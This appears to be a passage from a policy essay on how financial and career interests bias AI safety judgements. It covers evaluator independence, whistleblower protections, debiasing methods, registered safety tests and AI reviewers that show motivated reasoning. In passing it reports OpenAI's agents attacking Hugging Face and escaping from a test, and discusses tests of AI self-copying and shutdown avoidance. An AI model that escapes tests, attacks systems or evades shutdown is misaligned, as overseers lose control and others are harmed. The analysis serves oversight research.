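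Cain and colleagues think disclosure led some advisers to exaggerate more because they expected the guesser to discount their advice, and made others feel free to mislead someone who had been warned. Among advisers paid for high guesses, private estimates hardly differed with or without disclosure, so disclosure mainly changed what advisers were willing to say. The experiment is therefore better evidence about strategic exaggeration than about sincere bias.

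A follow-up with 261 people used local houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average and paired each adviser with the same guesser for four rounds. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested $236,137 when nobody disclosed the conflict and $255,394 when they had to write out the disclosure by hand.

Later experiments have had mixed results on whether disclosure does harm, and some suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms can prevent any harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. It may also work better when advisers can avoid the conflict, because they then benefit from being able to say they have none.

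A reader who learns that a safety report's author owns $44 million in shares still doesn't know how far to adjust the report's risk estimate. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side helps. An AI company could publish its own risk estimate next to one from an outsider who has seen the same evidence, owns no shares and has no other reason to please the company.

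### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire outside auditors since 1996. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile mill would cost roughly 40,000.

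*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' readings with independent measurements at the same plants and found that many of the auditors' readings were false. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, while 59% of the independent readings were over it.

Duflo and colleagues then ran a two-year trial with the state's regulator, covering 473 plants. About half the plants stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges rechecked 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

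Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The dirtiest had good reason to do so because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants.

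Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully where the plant had neither chosen nor paid them. The result therefore can't be due to better auditors joining the reformed system. But the trial tested all the changes together, so it doesn't show which mattered most. The changes also didn't end false reporting. For smoke particles, 39% of readings in the reformed system still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks.

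Gujarat's auditors often invented numbers, whereas an AI evaluator is more likely to be sincere. But even honest evaluators can give false reassurance when a company can choose among them. Suppose five honest evaluators each have an independent 10% chance of passing an unsafe model. A company with an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing if it is assigned one evaluator at random, but a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) if it can try all five and publish the best result.

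### How AI companies choose their evaluators

The arrangements at the leading AI companies in late 2026 resemble Gujarat's old system more than the reformed one.

| | Gujarat trial | Leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Random assignment | The company |
| Who pays | A central pool, at a fixed rate | The company, or the evaluator's own donors |
| Who rechecks the work | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | No standing body |
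| Who decides on access | The regulator's rules | The company, by negotiation |

Accenture is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company it assesses. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies have run a joint business group since a December 2025 agreement. An open letter from evaluators says embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

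METR is more independent financially. It refuses donations even from staff of the leading AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing to run the companies' models. Some of its donors fear an AI catastrophe, so any bias from its funding would probably be towards alarm. METR still depends on the companies for access, and METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report on the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

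Evaluators who need a company's permission to investigate it have a reason to keep it happy. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the two groups planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, and received a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. To their credit, they also disclosed that their drafting and editing decisions were influenced by the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

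Amodei promised evaluators the right to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. But sources told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

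On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms gave them much less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

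Anthropic has given six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Uninvited evaluators have even less access. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who probe models risk losing access to them or facing legal threats.

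*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the present system to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they disliked the rating. The paper proposes a fund, similar to Gujarat's central pool, that AI companies would be legally required to pay into. A separate administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company would gain nothing by withholding information.

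Tech Policy Press published a similar proposal for a common fund that would start with money from members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This would be quicker to set up than a compulsory fund, but companies could stop contributing after a report that criticized them.

Finding impartial evaluators may be as hard as paying them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that many experts own stock in AI companies, and that excluding them all could leave too few to do the work. It suggests public registers of interests and a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. Neither measure would do much about selection. Kalkar and colleagues note that evaluators and AI company staff often have the same friends and ideas about risk, so an evaluator who owns no stock may still make the same mistake as the developer.

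The law is starting to require audits, but AI developers will still choose their auditors. From 2028, Illinois will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The auditors must be financially independent. California passed a law in September 2026 to certify evaluators, but it doesn't require any company to use one.

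### Protecting people who speak

A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would release most former employees from theirs, after press reports about the terms that Kokotajlo had refused. Since 2022, California has barred employers from using such agreements to hide unlawful acts at work. However, much of what worries AI researchers is lawful, so this rule does not cover it.

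California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses the problem more directly. It bars developers of the most advanced models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models, as Coxon did, may not qualify.

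SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators, so it would not clearly protect a researcher for what they told METR. At least one of the three dismissals at OpenAI concerned disclosures to METR.

European law is broader in this respect. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects workers and contractors who report breaches of certain laws, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It also protects people who go public when the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger. But most researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States.

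Federal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies comes mainly from general laws. Since its listing, Anthropic has been subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. The act could protect a researcher who reports that the company misled investors about a safety failure, but probably not one who reports only the failure itself. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report substantial dangers to the public even when no law has been broken.

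These rules can reduce strategic silence and make it harder for a company to remove its critics, but they do little to protect people who simply disagree. A researcher who puts the risk at 30% when the chief executive says 10% has no incident to report, and a manager can stop inviting that researcher to meetings without doing anything a court would recognise as retaliation. The AI-specific protections are too new for anyone to have measured whether they make staff speak more freely.

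### Trustees, committees and promises

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to give power to people with no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees own no shares but can appoint a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority. This addresses the influence effect where it could do the most damage. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Directors also rely on executives for most of what they know about the company, and that information can mislead them just as easily if they own no shares.

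A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board of OpenAI's business. The foundation owned about 26% of the company when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. If it still held that share at OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 10% fall would cost it more than $30 billion that it would have spent on charitable work. Its directors could therefore want the company to prosper for entirely unselfish reasons, like an employee who has pledged shares to charity.

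The foundation's safety and security committee can delay a model. Not For Private Gain reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has said it formally asked for a delay twice and met no pushback. The campaign found this encouraging, but noted that outsiders know little about when or why the committee acted. Executives may have accepted the requests because they respect the committee, or because it has never asked for anything that would have disrupted the business much. A request for a long delay just before the share sale would be a better test of whether executives defer to it.

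Promises made in advance have a similar weakness. Ulysses could rely on a crew with orders to ignore him, but a company that promises to pause can usually release itself, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A promise is likely to hold against a company's interest only if

pF > g

where g is what the company gains by breaking it, F is the penalty, and p is the chance that somebody detects the breach and imposes the penalty.

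SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish, and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. A company can change its policy instead of breaking it, as long as it publishes the new version and gives its reasons. The law still makes a secret breach riskier, and the bad publicity might cost far more than the fine. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware are potentially stronger, because the company can't change them alone.

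### One company or all of them

Reforming one company does little about selection between companies. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, there was a 58% chance that at least one of five groups would build a harmful project. If perfect safeguards kept one group from building it, the chance would fall only to 50%, because the other four could still go ahead.

Requiring every project to get approval from one independent examiner would help much more. If the examiner's errors were as large as the groups' but independent of theirs, the harmful project would go ahead only if at least one group wanted it and the examiner also overrated it enough to approve it. The chance of both is 0.58 × 0.16, or about 9%. If groups could try up to five such examiners until one approved, the chance would rise to about 33%. The single examiner would also wrongly block 16% of projects that were as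 beneficial as this one is harmful.

Industry-wide rules would also make some remedies easier for each company to adopt. A company that decided on its own to pay researchers in cash instead of shares could lose them to rivals, but this would be less likely if every company had to do the same. Competing employers who agreed to this among themselves would probably break competition law, so a legislature would have to require it. Similarly, a compulsory delay would weaken the race belief as a reason to continue, at least for the rivals it covered.

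By October 2026 the United States had no such federal rule. Kalkar and colleagues list a discussion draft and a bill that would require regular outside assessments of the largest developers, but Congress had passed neither. The accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September was voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding".

The content of a national rule could still reflect the developers' interests. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, with thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They object that this leaves out more common harms. The bill also leaves out slower dangers that would not count as imminent, where a developer's judgement is hardest to check. An American rule also would not bind a developer in another country, so the most optimistic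 group could still go ahead if it was based elsewhere.

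## Research and reasoning practices that might reduce bias

Researchers can change how they reason without a new law or pay scheme. The easiest step is to learn about bias and watch for it in themselves. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit hopes that knowing how convenient ideas spread can act as "a weak antibody" against them. He advises readers to pause when an idea relieves their discomfort about AI surprisingly well, especially if it makes them the hero.

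### Why knowing about bias is weak protection

People who learn about a bias tend to see it in others more than in themselves, a pattern psychologists call the bias blind spot. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, described common biases to 653 Canadians and Americans and asked how strongly they and the average participant showed each one. On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave others 4.73 on average and themselves 4.20. They rated themselves lower on all 14 biases.

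Scientists tend to judge their own research more favorably than other people's. In *Bounded research ethicality*, Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024) surveyed 11,050 researchers in Sweden. On average, the researchers thought they followed good research practice better than others in their field, and that their field followed it better than other fields. According to *Biases in ecological research*, scientists see much less risk of bias in their own studies than in other people's, and the gap is twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers. Senior scientists may have learned to avoid some mistakes, but they may also have stopped checking their work for them.

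Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people much from bias. Mandel and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which people with higher cognitive ability had larger blind spots about their own biases, even though they were generally no less biased when tested. A later study that used different biases did not find these larger blind spots.

Part of the blind spot may come from how researchers ask about it. If a questionnaire says that people tend to show a certain bias, participants have reason to think the average participant shows it, but they learn nothing about themselves. Mandel and colleagues tested three explanations and found the most support for this one. Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, also found that the blind spot faded when people predicted their own and others' thoughts and behaviour at the same time. This lends some support to Kulveit's hope, since a team could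 ask in one meeting how it and its rivals might each misjudge a risk.

But people who admit a bias can still have it. A warning alone did not help in the mock lawsuits, but Babcock and colleagues had more success when they also asked people to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap between the two sides' guesses shrank by more than three-quarters, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs without these instructions. Kenyon and Beaulac, cited by Peloghitis and Smith, similarly thought that techniques people have to remember and apply on their own, at the moment of judgement, would rarely reduce bias much.

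### Considering the opposite

Asking people to be fair is less effective than giving them a specific question to answer. The psychologist Charles Lord and colleagues showed people with firm views on the death penalty some evidence that it deters murder and some that it doesn't, and both sides became more extreme. Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017) describes a follow-up in which some people were told to be as objective as possible, like a judge or juror, which didn't help. Others had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. This group did not rate studies they agreed with more highly than those they disagreed with, and their views did not become more extreme.

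Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that considering the opposite also helped people test their impressions of someone's personality. The technique can also help experts resist anchoring, in which a number people have just heard pulls their own estimate towards it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that the number had less influence on experts who first listed arguments against it. If someone opens a meeting about an AI model by putting the risk at 2%, the others could each write down reasons why that might be too low before giving their own figure.

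People using the technique can also overcorrect, since those with different prior beliefs can reasonably judge the same study differently. The question can still prompt them to notice that they applied different standards and to explain why.

Training can make such habits last for a while. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had people watch an instructional video or play a computer game that gave them practice and feedback on their own biases. A single session had medium to large effects. The games reduced bias by more than 30% immediately and by more than 20% at least two months later.

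In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether training helps when nothing reminds people of it. They asked 290 graduate students to decide whether a motor racing team should compete, in a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned about cold weather. Because of the course timetable, some students did the training before the case and others afterwards. Those who had already trained were 19% less likely to choose the worse option. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, the effect was as strong after 43 days or more as after 11. But the students had no financial stake in the racing team, so the experiment can't show whether training would work on people with a lot of money at stake.

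### Having to justify a judgement

In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgements to others. They found that accountability often failed to improve people's reasoning. People who knew what their audience thought tended to move towards that view, and people who had already committed themselves looked for ways to defend what they had done.

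Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to examine their own reasoning if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, want an accurate answer, and care more about how people reached their answer than about which answer they reached.

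A safety researcher who reports to a chief executive with a launch date in mind works under few of these conditions. The company could do better by telling the researcher at the start that a reviewer drawn at random from a panel with mixed views will question the method. It could also promise to judge the researcher on the method, even if the result delays the launch.

### Fixing the test before the result

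Some scientific journals use a format called a registered report, in which researchers submit their question, method and planned analysis before they collect any data. Reviewers can then criticise the plan while there is still time to change it. If the editors accept it, they promise to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. This means the researchers don't need an exciting result to get published.

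Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. Of the main hypotheses they checked, 96% were supported in the ordinary articles and 44% in the registered reports. Psychologists may choose the format for claims they doubt, and 41 of the 71 reports were attempts to repeat earlier work. But only half of the 30 original studies found support. Part of the difference probably comes from ordinary studies that failed and were never published, so the difference doesn't measure how much individual researchers fool themselves.

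An AI company could register a safety evaluation in much the same way. Before testing an AI agent for office work, for example, it might commit to the following plan.

| What the plan fixes | Example |
|---|---|
| Threshold | No more than 5 unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks |
| Test | 1,000 listed tasks on a sealed network, run once, with a written definition of an unauthorised action |
| Action | Release the agent if it passes; if it fails, delay the release and retrain it |

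The company has to specify in the plan how many times it will run the test, because a dangerous agent can pass by luck. An agent that averages 8 unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks would have about a 19% chance of passing a single run. If the company ran the test three times and reported the best result, that chance would rise to about 47%.

A company can rewrite a plan that only it holds, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. If the company gave an outside body a dated copy, a late change would at least be visible. Testers will sometimes find a danger nobody anticipated, so the plan should allow the company to be stricter than it promised but require outside approval for it to be more lenient. This rule would delay some safe models.

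A commentary on three replication studies recommends analysis blinding as another safeguard. Someone alters the data to hide the main effect but leaves everything else intact, so analysts can decide what to exclude without knowing which choice would give the result they want. A safety team could mix transcripts from a new model and an older one and remove the model labels before anyone decides which actions were unauthorised.

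### Working with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The participants were 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and by video call, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds by 2030. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant.

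The two groups' views hardly converged. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants attributed changes in their estimates to something other than the project's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

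Those figures understate how much the groups agreed. Both thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at most economically useful mental work by 2100. The worried group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as extinction or a large fall in human wellbeing, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. They disagreed mainly about speed. The worried group expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

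Some of the disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

One of the most useful questions for narrowing the gap between the groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by 2030, that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of that gap. Now that OpenAI's agents have escaped from a test, the institute could ask the same 22 people the original question again. If the sceptics had hardly changed their estimates, they would have to explain why the escape was not the kind of demonstration they had in mind.

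The participants were not AI developers defending their own companies. Open Philanthropy, which had spent heavily on AI safety, funded the project, and its staff helped find the worried participants. Both sides may also have cared about their peers' opinions, since one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk.

Scientists who have tried adversarial collaboration mostly think it is worth the trouble. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 projects. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration but thought the results were better. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. One respondent said that people rarely change their minds much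 but "just open them a little wider". All 29 had finished or nearly finished their projects, so the survey leaves out people who gave up.

Opponents can also agree on a test that doesn't address their main disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that looking for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers to test minor claims. A developer and a critic might agree to test whether today's models obey a shutdown command, even though they disagree about the behavior of much more capable models.

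### Scoring forecasts

Forecasters who know that someone will check their predictions have a reason to be accurate. The usual measure is the Brier score,

B = (1/n) Σ(f − o)²

where n is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an AI company runs ten safety tests and three of them reveal a serious fault. A manager who had put the chance of a fault at 10% each time would score 0.25, while a colleague who had said 30% would score 0.21. Over many tests, such scores could reveal a habit of optimism that no single test would prove.

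Forecasting tournaments are less useful for distant dangers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months without changing each other's minds much. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Karger and colleagues suggest this is because forecasters look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they don't risk being embarrassed by the outcome soon. This could apply to confident optimists too.

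Scores from the same tournament don't show whom to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. But across all the questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own field. Forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk.

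Waiting for the outcome won't do much to show which group is right. Suppose an observer thinks the worried group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% are equally likely to be correct, and each group spreads its risk evenly over the years from 2026 to 2100. If no catastrophe happened by 2030, the observer should lower the probability that the worried group is right from 50% to only about 49.7%.

A single percentage can also hide how little anyone knows. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. Suppose you know that one of its six sides has a star and two don't, but you haven't seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, but it could be as high as four in six. A developer could likewise give one figure for the risk that the evidence establishes and another for the risk that it can't rule out. The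 wider the gap, the more easily a developer's wishes can influence a single best guess.

Moral claims can't be scored against outcomes, because no future event will show whether, for example, it would be good for AI to replace humanity.

### Convictions that no outcome will test

Dai's worry that people who work on AI are too confident in their own philosophy suggests asking outside philosophers to review it. They could at least find hidden premises, such as the assumption that a more intelligent mind would be kinder. But philosophers have biases too. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the wording and order of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers, including those who said they were experts on the dilemmas, as much as other academics. Making the philosophers wait before answering and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce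 these effects.

A company would therefore learn more from several reviewers who disagree with one another than from one eminent philosopher. It should also publish the objections it can't answer. Reviewers will still miss problems nobody has thought of. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Dai discusses "illegible problems", crucially important problems that almost nobody has noticed.

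Developers can also write down in advance what would change their minds. The exercise is useful even if they can't think of anything, and it is easiest when a moral view depends on a factual claim. Someone who thinks any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover the same moral truths might write that they will become less confident if differently trained AI systems disagree more about morality as they become more capable. Someone who wants AI to inherit the future because it will be conscious could say what evidence would make them doubt that it will be. People can still make excuses when the evidence arrives, but a dated statement makes the excuses easier for colleagues to see.

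In the reversal test, you apply Lord's question to arguments by asking whether the same argument would persuade you if a rival made it. An Anthropic employee who thinks the company must keep building because less careful rivals won't stop could imagine hearing the same argument from a Chinese company that considers Anthropic careless. If the argument now seems weak, the employee has to name a relevant difference between the companies, such as a better safety record, which other people can examine. A successionist who thinks that greater intelligence entitles AI to replace us could ask whether it would also entitle a smarter alien species to replace us.

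Critics can use the test too. Someone who dismisses a reassuring study because a company paid for it should ask whether they would dismiss an alarming study that a safety charity paid for. But passing the test shows only that a person is consistent. Two companies could each accept the other's reasons for racing and both be wrong.

Nobody seems to have measured whether these three practices improve philosophical judgement, and that would be hard to do without knowing the right answers. An experiment could measure a narrower effect, such as whether people who had taken the reversal test judged identical arguments from friends and rivals more similarly.

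### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer can favour a conclusion even though it has no shares or career to protect. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, August 2026) reported 1,800 runs in which four AI agents analysed invented data on medicine, elections and war. In the medical task, each agent used 20,000 patient records to decide whether an exposure causes throat cancer. The exposure was alcohol in some runs and a COVID-19 vaccine in others, but the numbers were the same. All four agents had already indicated that alcohol was the more likely cause.

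The records also listed medical visits and medication from after the exposure. An analyst should not adjust for these, because the exposure may have influenced them. Yang made one dataset in which the exposure was harmful but adjusting for them hid the harm, and another in which the exposure was harmless but adjusting for them made it look harmful. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent preferred the analysis with this mistake.

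| Agent | Harmful, called alcohol | Harmful, called vaccine | Harmless, called alcohol | Harmless, called vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GLM made the mistake more often when it supported what they already believed, whichever direction that was. Yang calls this pattern suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, though it doesn't require the agents to want anything. Prior beliefs can properly influence a conclusion, but they don't justify switching methods to reach it. GPT-5.6 Sol often followed a fixed rule regardless of the intermediate results, and avoided the mistake entirely.

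Clearer instructions narrowed the gap between GLM-5.2's findings on alcohol and vaccines. When it analysed the harmful exposure, it found harm in every alcohol run but only 12% of vaccine runs, a gap of 88 percentage points. The gap fell to 72 points when the instructions specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when they also stated that the visits and medication came after the exposure. A registered plan would therefore probably make an AI reviewer more reliable, though not completely.

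A company that asks its own model to review its safety evidence may get a biased review, because it trained the reviewer. The company could remove its name from the evidence, or submit the same report under a rival's name and compare the verdicts. Asking four different models may add less than it seems, since the four in Yang's study shared the same prior beliefs about alcohol and vaccines.

AI may be more useful for organising human disagreement than for settling it. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to sort the claims in a dispute between psychologists and suggest experiments, which people then refined. After the results came in, the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The project had no comparison group, so the camps might have converged without AI. Another approach has two AI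 systems argue opposite sides of a question while a person judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) explores this as a way to help people whose own beliefs may bias them.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* found that such conversations also worked on people who thought they were talking to a person. A developer might therefore respond just as well to a human critic with equally detailed evidence, even though people may more readily suspect a human than an AI system of taking sides.

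### A release decision

Suppose a team wants to release the office agent from the earlier example. The team first registers its test plan, which sets a threshold of 5 unauthorised actions in 1,000 tasks. Before the test, team members record their forecasts. The product lead gives the agent a 10% chance of failing, and the safety lead gives it 60%.

The agent takes 9 unauthorised actions, so it fails. The product lead then notices that 4 of the 9 occurred in tasks with ambiguous instructions. Without those, the agent would pass with 5. The objection is reasonable, but when the team applies the reversal test, it finds that nobody would have looked for ambiguous tasks if the agent had passed. A colleague who hasn't seen the results therefore checks all 1,000 tasks and marks 200 as ambiguous, including the 4 that the product lead found. The other 800 tasks contain 5 unauthorised actions, or 6.25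 per 1,000, which is still above the threshold, so the team delays the release as it promised.

The product lead's Brier score for this forecast is 0.81 and the safety lead's is 0.16. One result could be luck, but if the safety lead also scores better over the next 20 releases, the team should give more weight to the safety lead's forecasts.

The team also chose the threshold. If owning shares led its members to accept 5 unauthorised actions when they would otherwise have insisted on 2, the registered plan, the forecasts and the reversal test could all work as intended without revealing that bias. An opponent who helped write the plan would have had a reason to question the threshold of 5.
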